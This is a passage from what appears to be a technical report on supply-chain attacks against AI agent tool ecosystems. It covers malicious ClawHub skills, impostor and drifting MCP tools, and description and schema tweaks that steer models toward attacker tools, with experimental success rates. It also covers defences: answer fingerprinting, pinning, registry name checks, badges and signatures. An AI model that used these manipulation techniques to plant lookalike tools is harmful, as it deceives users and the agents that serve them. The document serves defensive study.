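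On ClawHub, impersonation of a particular publisher seems to have been less common. Koi Security's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* sorts the 341 malicious skills by what they offered, and 281 fall into five groups: cryptocurrency tools, bots for betting on the prediction market Polymarket, YouTube utilities, automatic updaters, and tools for finance and social media. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* describes 386 skills published within three days around the start of February, all disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. They communicated with the same server as 28 earlier skills, so this too was probably a single campaign.

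Most of these skills were falsely presented as useful, but not as the work of anyone in particular. Many had a brand in the title, but, as with model names on Hugging Face, that alone is not a claim about the publisher. If only a false claim about the publisher counts as impersonation, probably only a small share of these skills qualify. The fake command-line tool that Snyk found is one of the clearer examples.

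The share of all skills that are malicious is just as uncertain. Unit 42 cites a report by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, around a hundred times the rate that Liu and colleagues found. The two studies used different standards of proof and covered different registries, and the one Bitdefender studied was new and in the middle of a wave of attacks. In a test that Liu and colleagues cite, Cisco's scanner, which does not run the skills, rated 10.7% of them as critical. Some of these may be harmless, because ordinary programs often read settings and contact servers in ways that look suspicious.

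*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the number of skills, not infected computers, and its total may include many skills that others had already found. Because of this possible overlap, counts from different companies should not be added together. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on a much larger collection of 35,878 skills, but these were submitted for analysis, so suspicious skills may be overrepresented. The collection is therefore better for studying how attacks work than for estimating how common they are.

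These differences affect which defence would help. Checking the publisher could have exposed the brand imitations that Liu and colleagues found, and the fake Paperclip organisation, because each had a genuine publisher to compare with. It would have done little against a malicious wallet tracker whose publisher impersonated nobody, because such a tool, like an uncensored model, has no original.

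## Same name and description, different behaviour

An impostor can copy a genuine tool's name and description word for word and still do something else when an agent calls it. A genuine tool can also drift, meaning that it changes after somebody has checked and accepted it. Shen and colleagues put both problems in one category because similar defences apply to them. An agent may see a copy and its original side by side, but it can compare a changed tool only with whatever record somebody kept of the old version.

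### How an agent picks a tool by its text

Each MCP server gives the host a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The host merges the lists from all connected servers and passes them to the model, which never sees the code behind a tool. The model replies with a tool's name and the inputs for it, and the host sends the call to a server. If there are too many tools for the model to read, a search program called a retriever first shortlists those whose text best matches the request.

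MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server, but not across servers. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, analysed metadata for 367,174 tools and found 169 records named send_email, with 78 different sets of inputs. None of the servers had broken the uniqueness rule. As *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, such a collision exists only once a host merges the servers' tool lists, so nobody can find it by inspecting one server. A host that ranks its servers by trust can choose between a trusted server's tool and an unknown server's. If it trusts both servers equally, it has to guess or ask.

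Many hosts put the server's name in front of the tool's name to distinguish tools that share a name. This helps only if the host also uses the prefix to route the call, which Cursor did not do in Li and Gao's tests. The prefix also does not prove who runs the server.

Suppose a host offers one genuine tool and *k* copies with exactly the same text, in random order. Any method that reads only the text has to treat all *k* + 1 tools alike, so

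chance of choosing the genuine tool = 1 / (*k* + 1).

One copy of a tool's name and description reduces an agent's chance of choosing the genuine tool to 50%, and eight copies reduce it to 11%. A better model or retriever cannot improve these odds, because the names and descriptions are identical.

Models tend to favour tools in certain list positions, and real tool lists are rarely in random order. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools. It used the first correctly in 80.2% of test cases and the second in 13.6%. The choice between a genuine tool and an exact copy may therefore depend on which server the user connected first.

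### An impostor beside the genuine tool

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, connected five models to a genuine server and an impostor, and gave them a task meant for the genuine server. They built twelve versions of the impostor's tool. Its name either matched the genuine tool's or was unrelated. Its description was unrelated, copied, or rewritten to sound more authoritative, and its inputs either suited the task or did not.

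Impostors that had little in common with the genuine tool mostly failed. The models made the most mistakes when the name was the same, the description fitted the task and the inputs were compatible. An impostor with a different name could still be chosen if its description claimed authority and its inputs fitted, so a host that only checks for duplicate names would miss some impostors.

GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often called the impostor without comment. Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user which provider to use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied between the two. Asking is better than silently choosing the wrong server, but like other approval prompts, it helps little if the user sees only the names and descriptions. The main experiment tested only one kind of task, fetching and storing datasets, so it shows which conditions are dangerous but not how often agents choose an impostor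 in ordinary use.

### How much wording matters

An impostor can get chosen more often than the original by changing the text that the model uses to choose between them. Faghih and colleagues paired tools that worked identically and edited only the descriptions. With some edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the unedited one. In *ToolTweak* (2025), an agent based on DeepSeek chose a promoted tool about 60% of the time, compared with 20% expected from random choice. Agents based on Gemini and Llama mostly chose it 20% to 40% of the time.

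Praise also makes a description longer, so a model might be responding to the length. To control for this, *Advertising to Agents* (2026) adds neutral filler until the descriptions are about the same length. Length alone had a fairly small effect in Faghih and colleagues' tests of ten models, where the longer descriptions led to correct use in 48.1% of cases, compared with 39.0% for the originals.

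Those models are old, but newer ones are still sensitive to details that don't affect what a tool does. Li and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and changed one part of a tool's listing at a time. The schema had the largest effect. In the median case, the odds of choosing a tool with the favoured schema over one without it were about 46 to 1, after correcting for the order of the list. The corresponding odds for server names were about 4 to 1. Descriptions that explained the inputs also helped, while tool names had little consistent effect.

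In one test with two email tools, renaming a single input field in one tool meant that models chose it only 1% to 10% of the time, depending on the model. Such preferences are sometimes reasonable. When a request needed an input that only one tool accepted, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. The models were apparently judging whether a tool fitted the request, but an impostor can fit it as well as the original or better.

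### What a certificate of tool selection means

These experiments show that text can mislead a model, but they don't measure how reliable a complete system is when somebody keeps adding misleading tools. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) developed a method for measuring this in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. Their certificate gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on how often the system succeeds under a given kind of attack.

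Each trial starts with a user's request and a pool of 300 tools. A retriever shortlists ten tools and a model picks one. In each of ten rounds, another model adds five misleading tools, adapting them to the agent's choice in the previous round. The trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round. The researchers ran 1,000 trials and calculated the highest success rate compatible with the failures they saw.

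Before attackers added any tools, the four models tested picked a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time. Under two of the five kinds of attack, that rate fell to at most about 20% after ten rounds. In one, the added tools carried false signs of credibility, and in the other, near-duplicates displaced the right tool from the shortlist.

The drop from over 70% to 20% is partly due to the scoring, because a trial with ten rounds gives the agent ten chances to fail. A single round is a fairer comparison. For Llama-3.1 8B, the ceiling still fell sharply, from 81% with no added tools to 50% after one round of tools with false signs of credibility.

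Guaranteeing that a suitable tool reached the shortlist raised the ten-round ceiling for this attack only to 43%, so the model often rejected a suitable tool that was on the list. None of the five existing defences tested raised the ceiling above 50% for either of the two worst attacks. Removing near-duplicates raised the ceiling from 20% to 45% against crowding, but only to 22% against false credibility.

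The models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models that leading companies offer. A certificate also covers only the attack it was computed for. The success rate could be lower against a cleverer attacker, and it should be higher in an ordinary registry, where most publishers are not trying to deceive anyone.

### How often listed servers change

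A tool that was the right choice last month may have changed since. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) uses a full copy of the official MCP Registry, downloaded in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Kraishan could compare entries over time for the 8,900 servers that had more than one version.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
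| Any change in description, packages or remote address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| A "silent" change | about 3,600 | 40.6% |
| A rewritten description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| A remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

In this census, a change is "silent" if the identifiers stayed the same but the text or destination changed. Even a spelling correction in a description counts, and servers with changed descriptions make up about nine-tenths of the silent group. The 40.6% is therefore not the share of servers that secretly began to do something else.

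The 370 servers that moved to another host (here, another machine's internet address) matter more, because an agent that looks up the address again will send its data somewhere new without any notice. An outsider would have had to take over the publisher's account or domain to make such a change. Kraishan does not claim that any move was malicious and expects most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

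The remaining 12,743 servers had published only one version. About 21% of all 21,643 servers had changed their description, packages or address. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days and found that 75.2% of the servers never changed their entry, so about a quarter did, a similar share. The most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, but only 3.3% had a new description.

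Neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves. A server's registry entry includes a description of at most 100 characters, but not the tool names, descriptions and schemas that the model will read. The host gets those from the server when it connects, so a server could replace all its tools without changing its registry entry. The counts include many trivial edits, and may therefore miss the changes that matter most to an agent.

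Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Among servers with several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. This does not show that their publishers were malicious. Most high-severity findings concerned servers that anyone on the network could use without logging in, which is usually a result of carelessness. When Kraishan checked a sample of all findings by hand, only 56% were correct.

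Kraishan attributes the link to less careful developers, who both rewrite their listings often and leave weaknesses in their code. The comparison also did not adjust for code size, and larger projects had more findings. The scanner found no hidden instructions in any server's tool descriptions, although it would have missed well-disguised ones.

### Identifying a tool by its answers

When two tools have the same name and description, their behaviour may show which is genuine. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares a tool's answers with answers recorded earlier. It works in four steps.

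1. When somebody accepts a tool, the program sends it a set of valid test calls and stores the answers. It leaves out details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers. In the main experiment with an agent, the sets had up to 512 calls.

2. Before an agent uses the tool, the program draws a random sample of the stored calls and sends it to every candidate. The sample is secret, because an impostor that knew the questions could answer just those correctly.

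3. The program measures how far each answer is from the recorded one, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. If one of four simple fields in an answer has changed, the distance is 0.25. It then averages the distances for each candidate.

4. The program picks the candidate with the smallest average distance. It abstains if even that candidate is too far from the record, or if the next one is almost as close.

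Often there is only one candidate, for example when an impostor has replaced the genuine server behind an existing name. The program then only checks that the distance is small enough.

### How many test calls are enough

The number of calls depends on the margin *g*, which is the gap between the genuine tool's average distance and that of the closest impostor. If the genuine tool always repeats its recorded answers and an impostor gives a completely different answer to half of the calls, then *g* is 0.5. Let *N* be the number of candidates and *d* the chance of error that the user will accept. The closest match is the right tool with probability at least 1 − *d* if the number of test calls, *m*, satisfies

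*m* > (2 / *g*²) ln(2*N* / *d*).

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of *m* independent measurements between 0 and 1 is wrong by *e* or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2*me*²). With *N* candidates, the chance that any of the averages is that wrong is at most *N* times as large. If every average is less than *g*/2 from its true value, the genuine tool comes out closest. Setting *e* to *g*/2 and keeping the total chance of error below *d* gives the formula.

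For *g* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, ten candidates require 48 test calls:

(2 / 0.25) × ln(20 / 0.05) = 8 × 5.99 = 47.9.

A hundred candidates require 67 calls each, because the number of candidates appears only inside the logarithm. The total still rises from 480 calls to 6,700.

The margin matters much more. If *g* is 0.1 instead of 0.5, ten candidates require 1,199 test calls each. Nobody knows an impostor's margin in advance, so a user cannot calculate the right number of calls and can only decide how small a difference is worth detecting.

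These numbers apply when the program has to choose a candidate. If it may abstain, it needs a clear gap between the two closest candidates before it answers, and four times as many calls (192 for ten candidates in the example above) to be equally sure of giving an answer. The guarantee also assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that the program picks its test calls at random.

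Keeping the test calls secret matters as much as the number of calls. Suppose an impostor behaves exactly like the original on 90% of possible inputs. The chance that 32 random calls all miss the difference is 0.9³², or about 3%. If the impostor's developer knows the calls in advance, they can make it match the original on all 32, which raises the chance to 100%.

### What ProbeID achieved

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on stored answers from real tools. They gave each genuine tool eight impostors with the same description but altered answers. With at most 12 test calls, ProbeID picked the genuine tool in 95.6% of cases, while methods that read only descriptions stayed near the 11% expected by chance.

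The test somewhat favoured ProbeID because the researchers made the impostors themselves and left out genuine tools if none of the impostors gave different answers. The test calls were also fixed rather than random, so the formula does not apply to this result. Under a strict rule for abstaining, ProbeID decided only 15% of the cases, but it got all of those right. Checking whether the answers were exactly equal worked as well as the more elaborate distance measure, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping a record at all.

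In a more realistic test, the researchers gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced four servers with impostors that kept the same names and descriptions but returned some wrong values. They called a task tainted if the agent received at least one value that the genuine server would not have returned. ProbeID reduced the number of tainted tasks from 15 to 9 and the number of wrong answers reaching the agent from 93 to 20. It did not refuse any genuine tools.

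The benchmark's success score was perfect with and without the impostors, so a company that checked only whether its agents completed their tasks would not have noticed the impostors.

All the wrong answers that got through came from two tools. The first calculated a property of a mathematical object that the agent had to create beforehand. The test calls referred to objects that did not exist, so the genuine tool and the impostor returned the same error. The second converted batches of units, and ProbeID's generator could produce only seven different test calls for it, none of which used the altered conversions. More calls of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

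Checking every stored call took about 126,000 test calls over the 16 tasks. In a single run, an exact comparison with at most 32 calls per check took about 8,400 and left 8 tasks tainted. The check can therefore use far fewer test calls for tools that always give the same answer, but one run is not enough to show that it protects better.

### Real tools that changed

Chen and colleagues also recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 published servers and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Although they kept every server at its recorded version, the answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

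None of these seven changes is evidence of an attack. Three were in weather tools, whose answers should change with the weather. A fourth tool recommended documentation from Amazon's cloud service, and its answers moved further from the recorded ones until, after 55 days, they no longer matched at all. The remaining three tools gave different error messages after a reinstallation. Their own version numbers were the same, but the installer could choose among several versions of a library they depended on.

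The count is therefore better evidence about version numbers than about dishonest publishers. It also shows that an agent's software would have to decide which changes are acceptable. The researchers applied the exact comparison, which uses fewer resources, to the last set of answers. It refused three of the seven changed tools and one other tool that had only timed out. It accepted the other four changed tools, but three of them had only one recorded test call, too few for the comparison ever to refuse them.

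### What recorded answers cannot reveal

Test calls cannot detect a difference in behaviour that they never trigger, as with the two remaining tools in the agent study. They also cannot detect a side effect that leaves the tool's response unchanged. A tool that sends an email and secretly forwards a copy, as postmark-mcp did, can return the same confirmation as one that only sends the email.

If the tool was already malicious when somebody recorded its answers, ProbeID will treat the malicious behaviour as correct and might refuse a repaired version.

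Testing a tool also means running it. This is harmless for a unit converter, but testing an email tool could send hundreds of messages to real customers. Chen and colleagues recommend limiting test calls to tools that only read data, or running them in an isolated copy that can be reset. The small-firm owner who wants to send invoices through a remote email service may have no such copy. ProbeID is therefore more useful for tools that return checkable facts than for tools that act on the user's behalf, where a mistake can do more damage.

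### What to pin, and what it costs

Pinning means accepting only one recorded version or hash of an item until somebody approves another. Users can apply the same idea to a tool's definition or the address of its server. Each choice blocks some changes and lets others through:

| What the user pins | What this blocks | What can still change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Automatic move to a new release | Libraries the package depends on; any remote service it uses | Fixes wait until somebody approves a new version |
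| Hash of the package | Any change to the package file | Libraries outside the file; any remote service | Same, and somebody must record a new hash for every release |
| Tool definition | New descriptions or inputs | Behaviour behind the same text | Harmless edits need a review |
| Endpoint host | A move to another host | The program running on the same host | A legitimate move interrupts the service |

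Pinning an early version of postmark-mcp would have kept out the later backdoored release, but pinning mcp-remote would have left its users with a serious flaw after the developers had fixed it. Delaying updates therefore trades one risk for another, and somebody has to track security fixes for pinned items. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every library a package uses, prevents the problem that affected the three reinstalled tools, but it also delays fixes to those libraries.

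A host pins a definition by storing a hash of the names, descriptions and schemas that the server sends, and comparing it each time the server sends them again. The MCP Registry does not record these fields. Pinning would catch a server that rewrites a tool's description after approval, but not one that keeps the description and changes the code. A signed definition can also show who wrote it, but it does not reveal code changes either.

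Kraishan recommends that clients pin package hashes and endpoint hosts, and ask for consent again when a host changes. These requests would probably be rare, because the host changed in only 441 of the 37,160 version updates in the census, or about one in 84. Descriptions changed in 4,909 updates, or about one in eight. Asking users to approve every changed description would produce roughly eleven times as many requests, most of them about trivial edits, and users may start approving them without reading.

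Registry operators and companies that review servers for others can handle more of these changes. Bharti recommends repeating a review whenever the hash of a description changes, which would have meant about 39 reviews a day for a registry of some 19,000 servers. Reviewing every server once a week would take about 2,700 a day. Focusing on the servers that had changed most in the past would not work well, because the top 5% included only about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. New servers also can't be ranked this way because they have no history, and they changed more often than old ones.

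## What a registry can vouch for

A registry can check an entry once for everyone who might install it, but the check's value depends on what the operator looked at. The operator may know only that no other entry has the same name. It may also know that the publisher controls a particular account or web domain, that the publisher is a particular organisation, or that someone reviewed the contents. Users can easily take any of these checks as a general assurance that the entry is genuine.

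### Four claims and one lookalike domain

Suppose an email company called Fernpost owns fernpost.example, and a stranger owns fernpost-mail.example. The stranger publishes an email tool with Fernpost's title and description.

| Claim about the entry | What it excludes | Does the stranger's tool pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The name is unique | Another entry with exactly the same name | Yes, because the two names differ |
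| The publisher controls the domain in the name | Anyone without access to that domain | Yes, because the stranger owns it |
| The publisher is Fernpost | Everyone else | No, if somebody checked with the real company |
| Somebody reviewed the contents | Whatever the reviewer looked for and could recognise | Probably, if the tool is a clean copy |

Only the claim about the organisation rules out the stranger, and it is the hardest for a registry to support. The operator needs evidence from outside the registry, such as a link from a website already known to be Fernpost's, and two honest companies may share a name.

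Proof of domain control therefore helps mainly people who already know that Fernpost's domain is fernpost.example.

### How the official MCP Registry checks a name

The Model Context Protocol registry is still in preview, and its current rules tie each server's name to a GitHub account or a domain.

1. With a GitHub login, the registry lets the publisher use names beginning with io.github and their username. To publish under an organisation's name, the publisher must be one of its owners on GitHub. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have published or overwritten a server in the organisation's name.

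2. With a domain, the publisher creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the domain's DNS records or in a file at a fixed address on its website. At login, the publisher's software signs a timestamp with the private key. The registry fetches the public key from the domain and checks the signature.

3. The publisher submits an entry. If it points to a package, the registry looks inside the package for the server's registered name. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, that name belongs in the settings file of an npm package and in the README of a PyPI package, where a comment may hide it from readers.

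4. The registry stores the entry. The publisher can add versions but cannot delete the server, as Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

The package check works because the entry and the package must name each other. The stranger cannot list Fernpost's real npm package as their own because they cannot add their server's name to it. But they can copy the code into a new package and put their server's name there. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, a flaw also sometimes let publishers skip the check for container images, until the maintainers fixed it in version 1.7.9.

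A domain's owner also has to remove retired public keys from the domain's records. The registry tries every valid key it finds there, so somebody who stole a retired private key could presumably still publish if its public key were still listed.

According to the documentation, the naming system ensures that servers "come from their claimed sources". This is true only if "claimed source" means the domain or account in the server's name, not the company in its title.

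### Removing a lookalike, and its copies

Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid publishers from listing servers in a way that falsely implies affiliation with someone else. But its *Moderation Policy* commits only to removing illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. A working lookalike without malware therefore breaks the terms but isn't clearly covered by the removal policy. The policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

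When the maintainers do remove a server, they normally mark it "deleted" and keep its entry available to programs. Catalogues that copied the entry earlier have to notice the new status and decide whether to keep listing the server. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* recommends keeping the status up to date, but says only that catalogues "may prefer" to drop deleted servers. A lookalike can stay on offer for about an hour after removal in a catalogue that copies the registry hourly, and indefinitely in one that never refreshes the status. Removal also doesn't uninstall the tool from anyone's machine.

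If a withdrawn server's record is kept, catalogue operators can tell that the server was withdrawn and did not just fail to load. If a catalogue adds its own ratings or scan results, users see information from two operators on one page, and only the proof of control over the name comes from the official registry.

### What a "verified" badge adds

In *Organization Verification*, a Hugging Face forum thread started by abdusahmbzuai, a company complained that somebody else had registered its name and was using its logos. Staff replied that anyone can create an organisation under any name, and that the "Verified" badge shows that an organisation is who it claims to be. The disputed account had no badge. Staff suggested that the company register a variant of its name and have that verified, let staff ask the holder for a transfer, or complain to the legal department.

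According to a later staff reply in the thread, an organisation enters its domain and becomes verified if members have email addresses there. Staff told KhalidF in *Organization email domain pending verification* that they also review these requests. The stranger can easily create addresses at fernpost-mail.example, so verification depends on whether the reviewer notices that this is not the company's domain.

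GitHub's badge rests on similar evidence. GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization* says that organisations can verify a domain to confirm their identity, but this shows only that they own the domain. A badge would be harder to misread if it displayed the domain next to the word "Verified", because users could then compare the domain with the address they know.

A missing badge is weak evidence of a fake. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists the badge alongside a setting for organisations on paid plans, so a genuine publisher may lack one because it hasn't paid or hasn't applied. People also overlook missing badges. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* reported in 2024 that a program downloading a model had no way to tell whether the organisation behind it was verified. An agent can use a badge only if the registry includes it in the data it sends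 to programs.

### Scopes on npm and ClawHub

npm's rule that only members may publish under an organisation's scope protects @fernpost once the company has claimed it, but a stranger may have got there first. PyPI names have no publisher part, so a company's name in a package title there is no evidence of who uploaded it.

ClawHub, where outsiders held plugins under official-looking scopes in June, now enforces a similar rule. According to ClawHub's *Publishing*, the registry rejects any plugin whose scope differs from the account publishing it. Skill publishers also can't use "verified", "official", "audited" or a dozen similar words as topic labels, which might look like the registry's endorsement.

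If the wrong party holds an account name, the real organisation can ask the registry's staff to intervene. ClawHub's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists acceptable public evidence, including proof of a domain, the history of a GitHub project, trademarks and control of the matching scope on another package registry. Staff may transfer or reserve the name, hide the listing, add a redirect, ask for more proof or refuse.

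Evidence from another registry needs some caution. If the stranger was also first to register Fernpost's scope on npm, they could use that squatted name to support their claim to this one. A link from the company's long-established website is stronger evidence because it is harder to get just by being early.

Staff can't decide such cases from names alone. GitHub, for example, forbids similar names that mislead people, but says that a similar name isn't necessarily impersonation and that it considers the context. Somebody has to review each case, and the lookalike may stay up in the meantime.

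### Should a deleted publisher name ever be reusable?

Unit 42's tests with abandoned Hugging Face names showed the danger of letting strangers register them.

The argument for reserving such names permanently is that references to them remain after the account is deleted. The publisher cannot find every program, document and settings file that still contains the name, and software that looks up an item by name alone cannot distinguish the new holder from the old one. People who relied on the old name may have their passwords stolen, while a new publisher can usually choose another name with little loss.

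Permanent reservation, however, would let somebody register a company's name, delete the account and so prevent the company from ever using it. It would also help people who hoard names, because no name would ever become available again. GitHub prohibits holding names inactively for future use, but it considers releasing a claimed name only after a valid trademark complaint. It advises everyone else to try a number, a hyphen or an alternative spelling, which makes honest publishers look like impostors. Debian's developers had this problem when they had to call themselves DebianOrg on Hugging Face.

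Some re-use of names is harmless. MaxwellMeyer had renamed a personal Hugging Face account to PramaLLC, and then wanted that name for the company's organisation. Staff renamed the personal account so the company could have the name. A strict ban on re-use would have kept it from the only party with any evident interest in it.

Exceptions require someone to settle disputes, and settling them can also cause harm. In 2016 npm transferred the package name "kik" from a developer to a company called Kik. The developer withdrew his other packages in protest, including a tiny one that a lot of software depended on, and builds failed around the world.

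Operators have tried several rules between a permanent ban on reuse and immediate release. Under GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy*, when someone requests a name, staff contact the holder, write again after a week, and release the name if they hear nothing two weeks later. They rename the old account rather than delete it. Hugging Face staff said in *Claiming inactive username* that they neither remove inactive accounts nor transfer their names. That protects existing references, but it lets a squatter who does nothing keep a name indefinitely. ClawHub leaves the decision to its staff, who accept claims against deleted, inactive or unreachable owners.

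A waiting period gives users time to find old references, but only if something prompts them to look. A redirect hides the problem, as in the DentalAI example, so it should stop, or at least produce a warning, well before the name becomes available.

A tombstone is a permanent notice in place of a deleted item. A program that requests the item gets an error message that the publisher has left, and nobody can upload anything in its place. npm's placeholders for names that once carried malware work similarly. A registry can combine tombstones with re-use by releasing the publisher's name while permanently blocking the old titles under it. GitHub does this only for repositories above a usage threshold, which leaves less popular ones unprotected.

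Blocking every title that anyone else has downloaded seems the best default. A new Fernpost could then use its name without receiving requests meant for the old one. The same rule should apply even when staff transfer a name to its rightful owner, because existing users chose the previous holder's files. An exception for returning former owners would require proof that they are the same party.

The official MCP Registry has less control over this, because its publisher names come from domains and GitHub accounts that it doesn't manage. If Fernpost lets its domain lapse, the next buyer can put a new key on it and pass the login check. The published naming rules include no check for whether a domain has changed hands. Old entries remain, but under these rules the buyer could add a new version of an existing server, and programs that request the latest version would get it. The registry could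 reduce this risk by freezing a namespace when its domain expires or its GitHub account disappears, until staff confirm the new holder's identity.

### Is a popular entry more likely to be genuine?

Where no one has checked the publisher, people often rely on downloads, likes or stars. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A high count means that many people have used the entry.
2. If it were fake, some of them would have noticed.
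3. Those who noticed would have reported it, and the operator would have removed it.
4. An entry that is popular and still listed is therefore probably genuine.

Download, like and installation counts often don't show how many people downloaded, liked or installed something. Bots probably produced most of the fake Privacy Filter's downloads and likes, and a skill's installation count can include the same person several times. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) quotes a rule against rewarding people for likes, but the rule doesn't show that a particular count is genuine.

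UpGuard (2026) describes a campaign in which a group known for the SmartLoader malware copied a tool server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The group created five GitHub accounts for invented developers, and over three months the accounts copied one another's projects to imitate an active community. The group then submitted a version of the server containing a password stealer to an MCP marketplace, which listed it without a warning.

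An accurate count of downloads or likes can also give a repository's new owner a reputation earned by the previous one. According to *Tools Availability For The Step 3.7 Flash Model*, a forum thread that summarises Hugging Face's documentation, a repository keeps both counts when it moves to another owner.

Users are least likely to notice an impersonation when the copy works well. The fake Postmark server sent people's email as expected, so its users had no failure to report. Users can also knowingly prefer an unofficial tool, so even genuine popularity doesn't show who published it.

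Reports also take time, and most counters never go down, so a high total may consist mostly of users who arrived before anyone discovered the problem. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed on a trending list for about three weeks.

How much a count should change somebody's mind depends on how often genuine and fake entries reach it:

odds after seeing the count = odds before × (share of genuine entries with such a count / share of fakes with such a count).

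Suppose 30% of genuine entries have at least 10,000 downloads, compared with 1% of fakes. A count that high multiplies the odds that an entry is genuine by 30. If attackers learn to inflate their counts and 60% of fakes reach 10,000, the same count halves the odds. An attacker who needs to be found has more reason to buy popularity than an honest developer.

The available correlations are weak and concern safety rather than authenticity. In the census of the official MCP Registry, Kraishan found almost no direct relation between a server's GitHub stars and its security weaknesses. But servers with more stars had somewhat lower odds of a serious finding after adjustment for code size, age and other factors.

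Signals that take a long time to build are more useful because they are harder for an attacker to fake quickly, though the SmartLoader group did spend three months building them. UpGuard recommends checking when the account was created, whether its work goes beyond one project, and whether a copied project still lists its original author. In the Oura case, the missing author was the visible clue. Few users would know to look for it, but a registry could check for it automatically.

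### Who pays for an open or a curated registry

The size of a catalogue depends heavily on what its operator checks. In April, UpGuard counted about 57 servers in GitHub's MCP registry, which accepted only official servers, and more than 3,500 on Smithery and 16,500 on mcp.so, which it describes as unmoderated. GitHub's registry would probably keep out the stranger's email tool, but it would probably also keep out a useful tool by an unknown developer. UpGuard says developers usually start with the larger catalogues because those have the tools they need. Strict standards therefore protect fewer people if they make the list too short.

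Open publication leaves the checking to users. The official registry's terms disclaim all warranties and recommend evaluating every server before use. A large company can pay somebody to do that, but a small firm probably cannot, and an agent acting alone may not check at all.

Curation shifts much of the burden to publishers. Anthropic's terms for its directory of MCP servers require publishers to maintain a way to receive reports of security flaws and to investigate them. Anthropic has no obligation to include a server and can remove one at any time for any reason, so it can drop a suspicious tool without a long argument. But a developer whose income depends on being listed has little protection against a mistake. If the curator sells competing tools, the developer also has to trust it to be fair.

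Delays affect users as well as publishers. ClawHub keeps every new release out of search and installation until it passes automated checks, and does not publish a release if the checks repeatedly fail or time out. This could stop a malicious update before anyone installs it, but it also holds back a genuine publisher's urgent security fix, perhaps because of a fault in the checking software. ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* says staff can lift a hold once they confirm a false positive, and publishers may be able to see diagnostics for their hidden listings. Without those diagnostics, an honest developer would have little idea what to correct.

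An open registry can exist alongside curated lists, and the official MCP Registry works this way. StackOne, which publishes a guide to getting listed, notes that the operator of each downstream catalogue decides whether to show a server. A developer rejected by one catalogue can still appear in another under the same verified name. This protects users only if they know which catalogue their agent searches and what its operator checks. If Fernpost's server is missing from the curated list, the firm's owner can still start at fernpost.example, follow the company's link to the exact server name, and use the open registry to confirm that the name belongs to that domain.

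## What signatures and chains of trust prove

A registry's checks help only people who trust its operator and know which entry they are looking at. A digital signature can be distributed with the file, so anyone can check it, even on a copy from a mirror or a colleague's disk. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who the holder was, whether they wrote the file, or whether they knew what was in it.

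### How a lookalike gets a valid signature

The stranger who owns fernpost-mail.example can create a pair of keys, sign the copied email tool and publish the public key beside it. Anyone who checks the tool against that key will find the signature valid, because it is the stranger's own signature and not a forgery.

A signature check needs the file, the signature, and the key or identity of the expected signer. If the user takes all three from the stranger's page, the check will pass. The user therefore has to use a source that the stranger doesn't control, such as Fernpost's own website, to learn whose signature to expect.

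Some signatures come from the registry instead of the publisher. npm signs each release with its own key, according to Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*. That signature shows that npm distributed the file under that name, but lookalikes get one too, presumably including the fake postmark-mcp. By contrast, most package signing shows who built a package but not which registry distributed it, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), and a company worried about dependency confusion needs to know the registry.

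### Signing with Sigstore

Traditional signing requires a publisher to guard a private key for years and to make the public key easy to find. Sigstore, an open-source project, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and the project's documentation describe the process:

1. The signer logs in with a service such as Google or GitHub. The service issues a token that states the signer's identity, usually an email address. For an automated build, the token names the build workflow instead.

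2. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.

3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.

4. The software signs the file with the private key, which it never needs again.

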